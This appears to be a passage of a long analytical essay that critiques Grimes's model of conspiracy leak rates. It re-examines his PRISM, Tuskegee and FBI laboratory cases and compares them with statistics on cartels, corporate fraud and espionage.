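PRISM gathered data from American internet companies, and Edward Snowden revealed it in June 2013. The headcount comes from the NSA's anniversary brochure *60 Years of Defending Our Nation* (2012), which gives the agency's worldwide workforce as "more than 30,000". Grimes thought that far fewer people knew about the program, but used the whole staff as an upper limit. Robbins objected that this includes everyone from the director to the janitor, and that the real number could have been hundreds or even tens. If only 300 people knew, p would be 100 times higher.

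The true number could also be above 30,000. Snowden worked for the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton, according to NHPR's *Data Leak Could Undermine Trust In Government Contractor* (2013), so a count of NSA staff excludes him. Salon's *500,000 contractors can access NSA data hoards* (2013) reported that 483,000 contractors had top-secret clearance. Adding them all to the NSA's staff would lower p to 0.24 in a million. Few of these contractors probably knew about PRISM, but most NSA employees probably didn't either.

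Some people outside the intelligence agencies also knew about PRISM. The Director of National Intelligence's *Facts on the Collection of Intelligence Pursuant to Section 702* (2013), issued two days after the first reports, says that the companies knew they were supplying data, that a special court supervised the collection and that congressional committees received regular briefings. It also denies that PRISM was undisclosed, because the law behind it had been public since 2008. If so, only the details were secret, which makes it harder to say who could have revealed them.

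The dates are more certain. PRISM reportedly began on 11 September 2007, according to IRE's *Making sense of the government surveillance news*, a guide for investigative journalists, so it stayed secret for just under six years. Counting from the 2008 law instead gives five years and raises p to 5.0 in a million.

### The Tuskegee study

In 1932 the US Public Health Service began observing the course of untreated syphilis in Black men in Alabama. The CDC's *The Untreated Syphilis Study at Tuskegee Timeline* records that researchers enrolled 399 men with the disease and 201 without it, did not obtain their informed consent, and told them they were being treated for "bad blood". Peter Buxtun, who worked for the Public Health Service, brought the study to public attention in 1972.

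Grimes could not find historical staff numbers, so he used the service's current number of officers, 6,700. He expected this to be far too high, since the study had belonged mainly to a small division for venereal diseases. But the figure leaves out the staff of the Tuskegee Institute, which took part in the study. It also leaves out former staff who still knew about the study, and there must have been many of them because it ran for so long.

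He counted 25 years, starting in 1947, because in his view the study became unethical only when doctors withheld penicillin after it had proved to be a cure. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, calls this a moral error. The doctors had deceived the men from the beginning and kept them from learning what disease they had. Hagen also argues that the ethics are irrelevant, because the model is about how long people keep a secret, shameful or not. The CDC's *About The Untreated Syphilis Study at Tuskegee* dates the study from 1932 to 1972, a span of 40 years.

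The later start might be defensible if insiders had little reason to object before there was a cure, since the hazard could then have risen in the 1940s. But Hagen points out that many of those involved apparently still believed the study was justified even after penicillin. If their attitude didn't change, the first 15 years are as informative as the rest, and leaving them out makes the estimated leak rate too high.

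Using 40 years for Tuskegee lowers its p from 4.20 to 2.6 in a million. Its rate would then replace PRISM's as the lowest of the three, which Grimes uses for all his main results. In his model, a Moon landing hoax would take 4.6 years instead of 3.7 to reach a 95% chance of exposure. A vaccine cover-up confined to the CDC and the World Health Organization would take 54 years instead of 35.

### The FBI laboratory

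Frederic Whitehurst, a chemist at the FBI's crime laboratory, complained for years that its scientific work was unsound. Grimes counted 500 insiders, about the size of the laboratory's modern staff, because Whitehurst had exposed problems beyond the hair comparisons at the center of the later scandal. He noted that only 28 examiners carried out those comparisons. With 28 insiders, p would be 4.4 in a thousand, about 18 times as high as with 500.

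It is also unclear what the secret was. Grimes's account emphasizes hair analysis, where a later official review found that at least 26 of the 28 examiners had given misleading testimony. But *The FBI Laboratory* (1997), the Justice Department inspector general's report on Whitehurst's allegations, says his criticisms related mainly to bombings and explosives. Its *Executive Summary* concluded that some important allegations were substantiated but most were not. An examiner in one unit may not have known what was wrong in another.

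Grimes dated the secret from 1992 to 1998. Whitehurst wrote several hundred letters to his superiors between 1992 and 1997, so the bureau must have known of the problems by 1992. But The Washington Post's *FBI Lab Audit Finds Some Discrepancies* (1995) traces the complaints back to 1989, and *Part Two* of the inspector general's report traces the events behind them to the early 1980s.

The public also learned of the allegations well before 1998. The Justice Department announced in September 1995 that it was investigating them. In April 1997, the inspector general concluded that laboratory experts had given inaccurate testimony at trials, including one over the World Trade Center bombing (Los Angeles Times, *Faulty Testimony, Practices Found in FBI Lab Probe*, 1997).

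The next table shows how p changes with the dates, using Grimes's equation and 500 insiders throughout. The 1982 start date is an illustrative choice for "the early 1980s".

| Start and end of the secret | Years | Leak rate per million person-years |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 to 1995 | 3 | 525 |
| 1992 to 1998 (as published) | 6 | 245 |
| 1989 to 1995 | 6 | 245 |
| 1982 to 1995 | 13 | 110 |
| 1932 to 1998 | 66 | 21 |

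The last row uses the founding of the laboratory as its start date. Grimes calculated this version himself but thought it unrealistic, because early forensic scientists probably did not know that their methods were faulty and so could not have leaked the problem. The same reasoning makes any single start date doubtful, since different examiners must have noticed the problems at different times.

### Whether forty years refutes the model

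Hagen goes further and argues that the length of the Tuskegee study invalidates the whole analysis. In Hagen's view, if 6,700 people kept a secret for 40 years, no amount of mathematics can make it safe to dismiss a theory about a similar plot of similar age.

However, a single secret lasting 40 years is consistent with the model. At Grimes's lowest rate, the expected number of leaks from 6,700 people over 40 years is 0.00000409 × 6,700 × 40, or 1.10. The chance of no leak in that time is e^(−1.10), or 33%. The chance of exposure would reach 95% only after about 110 years.

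Hagen is right that these numbers don't justify dismissing a 40-year-old theory about a few thousand people, but the model leads to the same conclusion. His objection is stronger against Grimes's summary of his results, which says that conspiracies of 1,000 or more people "quickly become untenable". At Grimes's lowest leak rate, 1,000 people would have an even chance of keeping a secret for about 170 years.

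The precedent lends little support to theories about much larger groups. Over 40 years, a Moon landing hoax with 411,000 insiders would be expected to leak about 67 times at Grimes's rate and more than 40 times at the lower rate implied by Hagen's dates, so the chance of no leaks would be negligible at either rate.

### How little one exposure reveals

Even with perfect headcounts and dates, a single exposure gives only a very rough estimate of the leak rate. Suppose a secret came out after t years. A hazard below 0.025/t would have given it less than a 2.5% chance of coming out that early, because 1 − e^(−0.025) is about 0.025. A hazard above 3.7/t would have given it less than a 2.5% chance of lasting that long, because e^(−3.7) is also about 0.025. The 95% interval, the range of hazards that fit the observation reasonably well, therefore runs from 0.025/t to 3.7/t, with the upper end about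 146 times the lower.

The interval has the same relative width for any secret. PRISM had 60 times as many insiders as the FBI laboratory in Grimes's count, but each case provides only one observed exposure. Dividing the limits for the hazard by N gives the limits for p. For PRISM these are 0.14 and 20 in a million, so the published estimate of 4.09 in a million is far less precise than its two decimal places suggest.

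The close match between the PRISM and Tuskegee rates gives little reassurance either, because it is mostly luck. Their person-years differ by less than 8%, but two programs with exactly the same leak rate would come that close only about 4% of the time. The match would also disappear if either headcount changed.

### Pooling the three cases

In the nmrqip thread, Robbins objected to using only three cases, partly because one value was more than 50 times the other two. Tol thought three observations were too few to support any conclusion. Bauch replied that there had been no estimates before, that three were better than none, and that later researchers could add more.

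Three cases narrow the range considerably if they share a single leak rate. The usual estimate of a constant rate is the number of events divided by the total time at risk. The three programs had 3 exposures in 350,500 person-years, or 8.6 per million person-years.

The interval follows from the same reasoning as for one case. If the true rate were below about 1.8 per million person-years, the chance of getting three leaks in so few person-years would be less than 2.5%, and if it were above about 21, the chance of the third leak taking so long would also be less than 2.5%. The upper limit is now 12 times the lower one, compared with 146 times for one case. All figures in the table are per million person-years.

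| Cases | Exposures divided by person-years | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 5.6 | 0.14 to 20 |
| Tuskegee study | 6.0 | 0.15 to 22 |
| FBI forensics | 333 | 8.4 to 1,230 |
| All three | 8.6 | 1.8 to 21 |

The single-case estimates are 44% higher than those from ln 2/(Nt), because dividing exposures by person-years amounts to assuming that L was 63% when the secret came out, rather than 50%. This difference is trivial compared with the width of the intervals. Tuskegee's disputed start date also makes a trivial difference by that standard, since using 40 years instead of 25 lowers the pooled rate only to 6.7 per million.

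For 1,000 people keeping a secret for two years, the pooled interval gives an exposure probability between 0.4% and 4%. The rate fitted to the FBI case alone with the standard formula gives 37%.

Given the large gap, the three programs may not have shared a leak rate. At the pooled rate, the expected number of leaks over the FBI laboratory's 3,000 person-years is 0.026, so the secret would have had only a 2.5% chance of coming out within six years. If PRISM and Tuskegee had leaked at the FBI's fitted rate, each would have had about 40 expected leaks before it was exposed.

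The 2.5% figure somewhat overstates the evidence against a common rate, because the FBI case was chosen after the fact for being unusual. A fairer figure is the chance that at least one of three programs with the same rate would account for so small a share of the total person-years, which is about 5%. The three separate intervals also overlap, between 8.4 and 20 per million. A common rate is therefore unlikely but possible.

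The result also depends on the doubtful inputs. If the FBI's secret dated from 1932, it would have had a 23% chance of coming out by 1998 at the recalculated pooled rate, and there would be hardly any sign of a difference. If only the 28 hair examiners counted, the chance would be about 0.1%.

There are other reasons to expect different rates. Hagen points out that the Tuskegee researchers published their findings in medical journals, that the FBI scandal was routine malpractice with no elaborate plot behind it, and that Snowden had to take extraordinary risks to reveal PRISM. Robbins adds that all three cases are American, that none involves a group of only 10 or 20 people, and that two come from agencies where secrecy is part of the job. If rates do vary this much, the pooled figure is an average over three programs that aren't a random sample, so its interval is of little use for predicting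 a fourth program's rate.

### Whether the lowest rate is a minimum

Grimes argued that his choices made p a lower bound on the leak rate, and he did not claim it was the typical rate. In each case he counted more people than could have known the secret, and spreading one exposure over more people gives a lower rate per person. He then used the lowest of his three results. Bauch defended the paper on the same ground, and Grimes repeated the argument in his COVID-19 paper, where he called the figure the lowest realistic value.

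The argument deals with one kind of error, which is counting people who didn't know the secret. If only a tenth of the people he counted knew about PRISM, the fitted rate per insider would be ten times higher, and the published figure would be too low. The argument also addresses Robbins's complaint that the rate is absurdly small given how much people like to gossip, because most of the people in the denominator probably had no secret to share.

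But the estimate can still be too high by chance. The fit assumes that L was at least one half when each secret came out. In the model, though, half of all secrets come out before L reaches one half, and for those the fitted rate is higher than the true one. So even if the headcounts and dates were exact, each of the three "lower bounds" would have an even chance of being too high.

If the three programs shared a leak rate, using the lowest fitted rate protects fairly well against overestimating it, though this falls well short of a guarantee. With an even chance of each fitted rate being too high, all three would be too high only one time in eight (1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2). If the programs had different rates, the lowest fitted rate applies only to the program it came from, and another program could have a lower rate still.

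The inputs also don't all shift the estimate in the direction Grimes intended. He wrote that he had used the longest realistic duration in every case, but he gave Tuskegee 25 years when 40 was at least as reasonable. His PRISM headcount leaves out contractors, including the one who leaked. He acknowledged that taking all three cases from exposed secrets could bias the rate upwards.

A more cautious modeller could use the lower limit of an interval. At the pooled lower limit of 1.8 per million, a Moon landing hoax would take about four years to reach a 95% chance of exposure under the standard formula. At the lower limit from PRISM alone, 0.14 per million, it would take 52 years. Grimes's argument against the largest plots can therefore hold at a rate well below his supposed minimum, provided the headcounts for those plots are right. For 22,000 people at the CDC and the World Health Organization,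 the same two limits give 77 years and nearly 1,000 years.

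## Secrets that never came out, and better ways to estimate the rate

Even the widest of these intervals depends on the assumption that PRISM, the Tuskegee study and the FBI scandal are typical of secrets in general. But all three came out, and Grimes could not have used them otherwise, because nobody can count the years a secret lasted without knowing that it existed. A sample collected this way contains no secrets that were kept, so it makes insiders seem more likely to leak than they are.

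Suppose a government starts 200 secret programs with 1,000 insiders each. The hazard is 0.1 per year in half of them and 0.001 in the other half, where the staff are more loyal. After 20 years, about 86 of the leaky programs and two of the loyal ones have come out. A researcher who averages how long the exposed programs lasted gets about seven years, which suggests a hazard of 0.14. The true average hazard over all 200 programs is 0.05.

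### Coady's objection and Grimes's reply

In Hagen's account, the philosopher David Coady disputes the claim that conspiracies tend to fail because they usually come out. Coady argues that we have no reason to believe they usually come out. No one can give an example of a secret that still holds, however many there are, so no one can work out what fraction of conspiracies have been exposed. He also argues that exposure need not mean failure, since many plots need secrecy only until they have achieved their aims.

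Hagen accepts that the second part matters less for testing old conspiracy theories, where the question is whether the secret would be out by now. But he adds that people who need a secret to last for decades may plan it more carefully than people who need it to last a year. If so, exposed cases are weak evidence about secrets designed to last, just as the 86 leaky programs are weak evidence about the loyal ones. Hagen also doubts that leaks constantly foil intelligence agencies, because the agencies presumably run covert operations all the time and the public hears of few.

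Grimes thought that his cautious estimates elsewhere outweighed the bias from using exposed cases. He expected the true leak rate for most conspiracies to be much higher than his estimate, since even small ones such as Watergate had come out quickly. But Watergate cannot support this, because it is also an exposed case, and he would not have known about small plots that nobody discovered.

His other estimates push in the opposite direction, because counting too many insiders makes p too low, while leaving out the secrets that held makes it too high. Either error could be the larger one. If Grimes counted ten times as many insiders as there were, and exposed programs like those he studied account for a quarter of all the person-years spent keeping such secrets, the true rate is 10/4, or 2.5, times his estimate. If he counted twice as many as there were, and exposed programs account for a tenth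 of the person-years, the true rate is a fifth of his estimate. Nobody knows either number, so his figure of about four in a million could be too high or too low, and he was wrong to call it a lower bound. His COVID-19 paper reuses the figure without returning to the problem.

Coady's argument shows that the fraction of secrets that come out is hard to know, but he asks for more than a modeller needs, because a secret can count as having held even if it is now public. If a government hides a program for 30 years and then publishes the files, the program provides 30 years of evidence about how well people keep secrets, and anybody can look it up.

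### Counting the secrets that held

Statisticians call such a program a censored case because observation ended before the secret leaked. The researcher knows only that the secret lasted at least until then. Medical researchers have the same problem when a trial ends with some patients still alive. They keep those patients in the calculation because dropping them would make the disease look deadlier than it is.

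The method starts from the probability of each observation, given a leak rate p:

- A program with N insiders that came out after t years had to survive for t years and then leak. The probability density for this is pN × e^(−pNt).
- A program that was still secret after t years only had to survive, which has probability e^(−pNt).

Multiplying these together for all the programs gives the likelihood, a measure of how well a given p explains the whole set of cases. If d programs came out, and all the programs together add up to T person-years, the likelihood is proportional to p^d × e^(−pT). Its logarithm is d × ln p − pT, plus a constant. The slope of this curve is d/p − T, which is zero when

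p = d/T.

This is the same division that gave the pooled rate for the three exposed programs, except that T now includes the programs that never leaked. These censored cases add to T but not to d.

Suppose that for each of the three exposed programs, two others of the same size and length stayed secret. T triples to 1,051,500 while d stays at 3, so the pooled rate falls to a third, from 8.6 to 2.9 per million person-years. Reducing the original rate by a factor of ten would require adding about 3.2 million person-years without a leak, equivalent to 32 programs with 10,000 insiders each, all kept secret for ten years.

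A researcher cannot simply add a few well-kept secrets to the three exposed ones, though, because the number added would determine the estimated leak rate. The cases have to come from a list compiled without regard to whether the secret got out, such as every program above a certain budget in a given country and decade. Declassified files are an imperfect source for this list, since officials choose what to release and may prefer to publish their successes.

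South Africa's nuclear weapons program is one possible censored case. It reportedly employed 1,000 people in all, and at most 300 at once. According to the National Academies, the country built six weapons during the 1980s and began dismantling them in July 1990. President de Klerk revealed this in March 1993. Counting from 1980, the secret lasted 13 years, which gives between 3,900 person-years (with 300 insiders throughout) and 13,000 (with 1,000).

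Adding it to the three exposed programs barely changes the pooled rate, which falls from 8.6 to between 8.3 and 8.5 per million. On its own, a program with no leaks can only set an upper limit on the leak rate. The chance of no leak, e^(−pT), falls below 5% when pT exceeds 3.0, so rates above 770 per million are unlikely with the smaller count, and rates above 230 per million are unlikely with the larger one. Both limits are far above the fitted rates for PRISM and Tuskegee, and the lower limit is almost exactly the FBI rate. Small programs that never leaked are therefore weak evidence of a low leak rate, because a few hundred people would usually keep a secret for a decade anyway.

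Whether South Africa's secret held is also debatable, because it counts as censored only if no insider had convinced another government before 1993. The National Academies point out that the Soviet Union learned the outlines of the Manhattan Project, and many technical details, from people who worked on the American bomb. Judged by what the public knew, that project stayed secret until the government announced it, years after it had leaked to Soviet intelligence. The National Academies also note that a state running a covert program can never be certain how far insiders have compromised it. Some apparently censored cases must therefore be leaks that only the recipient knew about.

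### Correcting for today's date

Often a researcher has data only on exposed secrets, because no list of well-kept ones exists. The researcher can still remove the part of the bias that arises because a recent secret can be in the sample only if it came out fast. PRISM began in 2007, so it had to come out within about eight years for Grimes to include it in a paper published in January 2016. Statisticians call this truncation. A truncated case is missing from the data altogether, whereas the researcher knows that a censored case exists.

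The remedy is to ask how likely each duration was, given that the secret came out in time to be counted. If a secret began s years ago and has a constant hazard h, the chance that it has come out by now is 1 − e^(−hs). The probability density for exposure after t years has to be divided by this chance:

h × e^(−ht) / (1 − e^(−hs)).

Multiplying these terms for all the exposed secrets gives the truncated likelihood, and the best estimate of h is the value that maximizes it.

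Suppose a researcher has a set of exposed secrets that all began 20 years ago and stayed hidden for eight years on average. If the researcher ignores truncation, the estimated hazard is 1/8, or 0.125 per year. Maximizing the truncated likelihood gives an estimate of about 0.06 per year, about half as high. At that hazard, 29% of the secrets that began 20 years ago would still be hidden.

The correction works poorly if the average duration in this example is ten years rather than eight. The exposures are then spread evenly over the 20 years, instead of becoming less frequent as fewer secrets remain hidden. This is what would happen if the hazard were tiny and nearly every secret were still hidden, so the best estimate of h is zero, and the data contain no information about how many secrets remain.

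Grimes's three cases come close to this. PRISM lasted six of the roughly eight years available, Tuskegee 25 of 69 (from his start date of 1947), and the FBI secret six of 24. If all three programs shared a leak rate, the truncated likelihood peaks at a rate of about 0.5 per million person-years, compared with 8.6 without the correction. By the usual statistical standard, any rate from zero to about 15 per million fits the data. With Tuskegee's earlier start date of 1932, the best estimate is zero. So with the correction, the three cases still rule out very high average rates but set no minimum.

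Truncation also accounts for only some of the missing secrets. The formula assumes that hidden secrets have the same hazard as exposed ones and differ only by chance or timing. In the example with 200 programs, it would lower the estimate from 0.14 to about 0.1, which is the hazard of the leaky programs, so the estimate would still barely reflect the loyal ones.

### Price-fixing cartels

Economists have studied this problem for decades in cartels, groups of firms that secretly agree to fix prices. Bryant and Eckard (1991), in *Price Fixing*, estimated the chance that US federal authorities would indict a cartel as "at most between 0.13 and 0.17 in a given year". They used the durations of 184 cartels that the Justice Department prosecuted between 1961 and 1988.

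Bryant and Eckard's model treats cartels as a population with births and deaths. New cartels form at random at a constant rate, and each existing one has a constant hazard of ending. These two rates determine how many cartels are active at once and how long they last, so Bryant and Eckard could look for the pair that best fit the recorded dates. García-Verdugo, Merino and Martín (2019), in *Probability of cartel detection in Spain*, report that Bryant and Eckard estimated that a new cartel formed every 54 days and lasted between 5.2 and 7.3 years on average. This implies that about 35 to 50 cartels were active at any time, counting only those that the authorities eventually caught.

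García-Verdugo and colleagues applied the same model to 70 Spanish cartels. The shortest lasted 69 days, the longest lasted 34 years, and the average was 9.4 years. Their estimate of 10.7% per year is close to one divided by that average, as it should be with a constant hazard. The table compares it with estimates from other places.

| Cartels | Period of the cases | Method | Yearly chance of being caught, as published |
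|---|---|---|---|
| United States (184) | 1961–1988 | Durations | 13–17% |
| European Union (86) | 1969–2007 | Durations | about 13% |
| Spain (70) | 2011–2018 | Durations | 10.7% |
| Developing countries (over 200) | 1995–2013 | Not stated | 24% |
| European Union | 1985–2009 | Capture–recapture | mostly 10–20% |
| United States | 1970–2009 | Bayesian model | 9–23% |

Capture–recapture comes from ecology. Biologists catch, mark and release some animals, then count how many marked animals turn up in a second catch. The economist Peter Ormosi treated firms convicted of price fixing as the marked animals and used those that authorities caught again to estimate the chance of being caught. The method works only for groups that can offend again after being caught, and a government program usually doesn't become secret again once it has been exposed.

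These figures are misleadingly similar, because most of them do not measure the chance of being caught. Harrington and Wei (2017), in *What Can the Duration of Discovered Cartels Tell Us…*, showed that durations can be used to estimate only how fast cartels end. A cartel can end because the authorities catch it or because its members fall out, and the durations of caught cartels cannot be used to separate the rates of the two.

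Suppose that 15% of cartels end each year. If they end only when the authorities catch them, none escapes. If the authorities catch only 3% a year and the rest collapse on their own, four cartels in five are never caught. In both cases, the caught cartels have lasted 6.7 years on average. Published figures based on durations are therefore upper limits on the chance of capture, and Harrington and Wei concluded that the number of cartels that escape cannot be estimated from the durations. Many economists had missed this, including Harrington, who admitted making the mistake in earlier work. A brief to a US appeals court had cited such estimates as evidence that more than two-thirds of conspiracies go undetected.

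Harrington and Wei also showed that caught cartels are a fair sample of all cartels if every cartel faces the same risks and cartels have been forming at a steady rate for a long time. Each cartel then has the same chance of being caught in any year, whatever its age, so the authorities are in effect drawing at random. Several economists had made the opposite mistake of assuming that caught cartels must be shorter-lived than the rest, because they would have lasted longer if nobody had caught them. The sample is biased when the risks differ between cartels. Cartels that are easy to catch are over-represented, which makes cartels look shorter-lived than they are. This can be offset by unstable cartels, which often collapse before anybody notices them and so are missing from the sample.

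In 81 simulations with different amounts of variation, the error in average duration was usually below 20% and never above 34%. Harrington and Wei's final estimate from real data was that a cartel has a 17% chance per year of collapsing, being discovered, or both.

For secrets in general, the error could be much larger. The simulated cartels collapsed on their own at average rates of 5% to 15% a year, so few could last for many decades. A secret about a past event needs no upkeep and can outlast everybody who knows it. Harrington and Wei's main point still applies to secrets. A secret can end without coming out, such as when the last insider dies or somebody burns the files. A modeller who looks only at how long exposed secrets lasted will add the rate of these endings to the leak rate.

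None of the cartel figures can replace Grimes's p. They count official convictions or endings of any kind, and an investigation may have started with a customer's complaint or an odd pattern of prices rather than a leak. They are also rates per cartel, not per person, because none of these economists counted the people who knew. At Grimes's lowest rate, a cartel would need about 40,000 insiders to have a 15% chance per year of a leak. If, hypothetically, 50 managers knew, the same yearly chance would mean a rate of up to 3.3 per thousand person-years, about 800 times his. Some of that gap must come from collapses and outside detection. Some may come from leniency programs, which spare a firm from punishment if it reports its own cartel. Economists disagree about how much these programs help. A Bayesian analysis of US cases found that they raise the chance of detection, but Ormosi concluded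 that cooperation between European and American authorities had probably done more.

### Corporate fraud

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, estimated the hidden cases without relying on durations. They used the collapse of Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest accounting firms, after the fraud at its client Enron came to light in late 2001. The collapse forced about a fifth of large American public companies to find a new auditor. Journalists, investors and the new auditors examined these companies with unusual suspicion.

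The companies had no warning of this, so they could not have behaved better beforehand. Dyck and colleagues compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large companies, counting only frauds that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. They assumed that Andersen's clients had been no more dishonest than other companies and that the extra scrutiny uncovered all of the clients' frauds.

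Suppose investigators found fraud at 6% of the former Andersen clients and 2% of the other companies (these numbers are invented). If the true rate was the same in both groups, 6% of the other companies were also committing fraud, and ordinary scrutiny had caught only a third of the offenders.

The real ratio was 0.29 for frauds that auditors detected, 0.34 for corrections to published accounts, 0.47 for securities lawsuits, and 0.52 for enforcement actions by the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Dyck and colleagues combined the first two kinds, which new auditors were most likely to catch, to get their best estimate of 0.33, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 0.45. They concluded that only one corporate fraud in three comes to light in normal times, and that about 10% of large public companies commit securities fraud in an average year.

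The first assumption is more doubtful, given Andersen's reputation after Enron. But its clients had looked no worse than other companies on eight measures of fraud from 1998 to 2000. The two groups again had similar rates of detected fraud from 2004 to 2006, once the extra scrutiny had faded. If the second assumption is wrong, and some frauds at former Andersen clients stayed hidden, then ordinary scrutiny catches less than a third of frauds.

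This design answers Coady's objection for one kind of secret, because an outside shock exposed many cases at once, regardless of how well people had hidden them. The nearest equivalent for government secrets would be the fall of a regime whose archives survived intact.

The result is the share of frauds that were detected, and it does not measure how fast they came out or how many people knew. It includes discoveries by auditors, regulators and lawyers as well as disclosures by staff. It cannot be compared directly with p, but it does suggest how large a correction for hidden cases might be. One detected fraud in three means two hidden ones for each that came out, as in the example where the pooled leak rate fell from 8.6 to 2.9 per million. The ends of the 95% interval give 2.1 and 3.9 per million. This correction assumes that hidden programs resemble exposed ones in size and length, and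 that government secrets come out about as often as frauds at companies that publish audited accounts. There is no evidence for the second assumption, and intelligence agencies have far more power than companies to punish people who talk.

### Spies among people with security clearances

Espionage is the only one of these fields that allows a rate per person-year. The US government's Defense Personnel Security Research Center (PERSEREC) keeps a database of Americans who spied against their country. *Espionage against the United States by American citizens, 1947-2001* (Herbig, Wiskoff and Riedel, 2002) analysed 150 cases. *Changes in Espionage by Americans* (Herbig, 2008) extended the period to 2007 and covered 173 people, using mostly public sources.

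The number of people with access to secrets is harder to establish, because the government published no official total before 2010. The Federation of American Scientists' *Number of Security Cleared Personnel Grew in 2012* reports that 4,917,751 people had clearances in October 2012. The total peaked at 5.1 million in 2013 and fell to about 4.2 million by 2015, according to the Federation's *Security-Cleared Population Continues to Shrink*. Only rough estimates exist for earlier decades. The Federation thinks the number in the last decade of the Cold War was comparable to the 2010 total or higher.

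If an average of two to four million people held clearances from 1947 to 2007, which is a guess, the 61 years contain between 122 and 244 million person-years. Dividing 173 spies by these totals gives between 0.7 and 1.4 per million person-years, well below Grimes's lowest rate of about four. In 1985, the worst year on record, the authorities arrested 11 Americans for espionage (Herbig, 2017, *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans*). With four million cleared people, that is 2.8 per million, still below Grimes's lowest rate.

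The result also depends on who counts as having access. ClearanceJobs' *How many people have a security clearance* (2021) reports that 4.2 million Americans were eligible to see classified information in 2019, but only 2.9 million had access. Using the smaller group would raise the rate for that year by about 45%.

This rate counts detections of spies, which may come long after the leak. John Walker, one of the 11 arrested in 1985, had by then been betraying US Navy secrets for 20 years. A rival government had those secrets from the beginning, but his spying exposed nothing to the American public until his arrest. Grimes's p concerns exposure to the public, so the two rates measure different things even though they share a unit.

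They also differ in how many secrets the insiders know. Grimes's p is the chance that somebody reveals one particular secret. A person with a clearance may know dozens, and the database records a spy no matter which secret he or she sold. The rate at which people who know a particular secret betray it to a foreign power could therefore be lower than the overall rate.

Other omissions make the espionage rate too low. The database leaves out uncaught spies, who belong in the numerator, whereas the kept secrets missing from Grimes's sample belong in the denominator. If the authorities caught only one spy in three, the true rate would be between about 2 and 4 per million. Because the database covers only espionage, it also usually leaves out officials who give classified documents to newspapers out of conscience or vanity. These people may be the most likely to leak a secret that the public would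 want to know about, and there is no comparable count of them.

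## Who counts as an insider, and whether people leak independently

Every leak rate, like the one for espionage, depends on whose person-years the modeller counts. For a single secret program, the choice can change the rate a hundredfold. There are three main ways to count insiders:

- Staff are all the employees of the institution that runs the program.
- Participants are the people whose work touches the program, whether or not they understand what it is for.
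- People in the know are those who know enough to reveal the program, however they found out.

A technician who maintains the program's servers is a participant but may have nothing to reveal. A member of Congress who attends a secret briefing knows the secret but isn't on the staff.

Counts of how many people know a secret are rare, but some exist for the warrantless surveillance program that President Bush authorized in October 2001, a forerunner of PRISM. According to a leaked report by the NSA's inspector general, quoted by the digital rights group EFF, more than 500 people had clearance for the program by June 2002, including members of Congress and a judge. The blogger emptywheel's notes on the same report, *working thread nsa ig report* (2013), put the number at 3,000 by January 2007, more than a year after the press first reported on the program.

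The New York Times revealed the program in December 2005, so it stayed secret for about 4.2 years. The table shows the leak rate for each headcount, calculated as p = ln 2/(Nt).

| People counted | N | Leak rate per million person-years |
|---|---|---|
| NSA staff (2012 figure) | 30,000 | 5.5 |
| People briefed by January 2007 | 3,000 | 55 |
| People cleared by June 2002 | 500 | 330 |

The number of people who knew of the program grew over these years, so the best figure is probably between the last two rows. That figure still leaves out anyone who learned of the program without a clearance. Using the staff count gives a leak rate close to PRISM's, but the rate per person who knew is at least ten times as high.

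### The objections to Grimes's headcounts

Grimes counted staff as insiders in almost every case. The philosopher M R. X. Dentith objects that this confuses a conspiracy's size with its structure. A plot can look big while only a few members know its full extent or aim (Dentith 2019, *Conspiracy theories on the basis of the evidence*). NSA employees who processed data need not have known that anyone had obtained it illegally, and FBI agents who relied on forensic evidence may not have known that it was weak.

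Hagen sees no reason why more than a few hundred people at NASA would have been able to reveal a Moon landing hoax, so the figure of 411,000 could be about a thousand times too high. He adds that NASA is part of the federal government, and nobody would count every federal employee as a member of the plot, so a modeller needs a reason to count all of NASA but not the rest of the government. Similarly, if a few scientists at the drug company Merck found a cure for cancer and their managers suppressed it, most of Merck's staff would not know, let alone the staff of Pfizer or Novartis.

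People can disagree widely about how many insiders a plot needs. Hagen describes a radio debate between Grimes and Andrew Wakefield, whose retracted paper hinted at a link between the MMR vaccine and autism. Wakefield alleged that scientists at the CDC had covered up such a link. Grimes said this would take 25,000 to 50,000 active collaborators, and Wakefield answered that it had taken five. We can infer little about a plot of five people from any plausible leak rate, so the case against Wakefield's claim has to come from the medical evidence.

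Grimes accepted in 2016 that only people with adequate knowledge of a deception should count towards N, and that such people might be a minority in some political plots. He made an exception for science, where he expected anyone working with the data to detect a fraud even if they were not part of it. In his COVID-19 paper, he gave the tobacco and fossil fuel industries as examples, because scientific research had exposed their efforts to mislead the public.

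This is a reasonable argument for counting researchers who would examine the faked data, but not for counting a drug company's sales staff. Hagen also doubts that scientists check so thoroughly, especially when they expected and wanted the result. The argument is weaker still for a secret government program that publishes nothing, because no outside scientists are trying to reproduce its results.

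### Matching the leak rate to the headcount

The objections to Grimes's headcounts also apply to his leak rate, because he used the same kind of headcount to calculate it. A past exposure gives information only about the hazard, which is the leak rate p multiplied by the headcount N. PRISM's six years of secrecy suggest a hazard of about 0.12 per year. That hazard is consistent with 30,000 people and a leak rate of 4.1 in a million, or with 300 people and a leak rate of 4.1 in 10,000, and no amount of data on when secrets come out can distinguish the two.

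A modeller must therefore count people the same way when applying p as when fitting it. Suppose only 300 people knew of PRISM, and 300 people also know of a similar new program, which must stay secret for half a year. The correct calculation is 0.00041 × 300 × 0.5 = 0.061, which gives an exposure probability of 6%. The published p would give 0.06%. The table shows the results when the counts match and when they don't, assuming the new program also has a staff of 30,000.

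| People counted to fit p | Leak rate (p) | People p is applied to | L after half a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 staff | 4.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 30,000 staff | 6% |
| 300 in the know | 4.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 300 in the know | 6% |
| 30,000 staff | 4.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 300 in the know | 0.06% |
| 300 in the know | 4.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 staff | 99.8% |

Counting staff works in the first row because the same fraction of the staff, 1%, knew the secret in both programs. If the fraction was f in the old program and is g in the new one, the result of a calculation based on staff has to be multiplied by g/f. But f and g are usually unknown, and there is no reason to expect them to be equal.

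Dentith complains that Grimes's overestimates of N, the number of insiders, favoured the conspirators when he calculated p, the leak rate, but counted against them when he applied the model to the Moon landings. Dentith is right, and this undermines Grimes's claim that his low p made the results cautious. Counting too many people at the NSA lowered p, but counting too many at NASA raised the predicted chance of a leak, which cancelled the effect.

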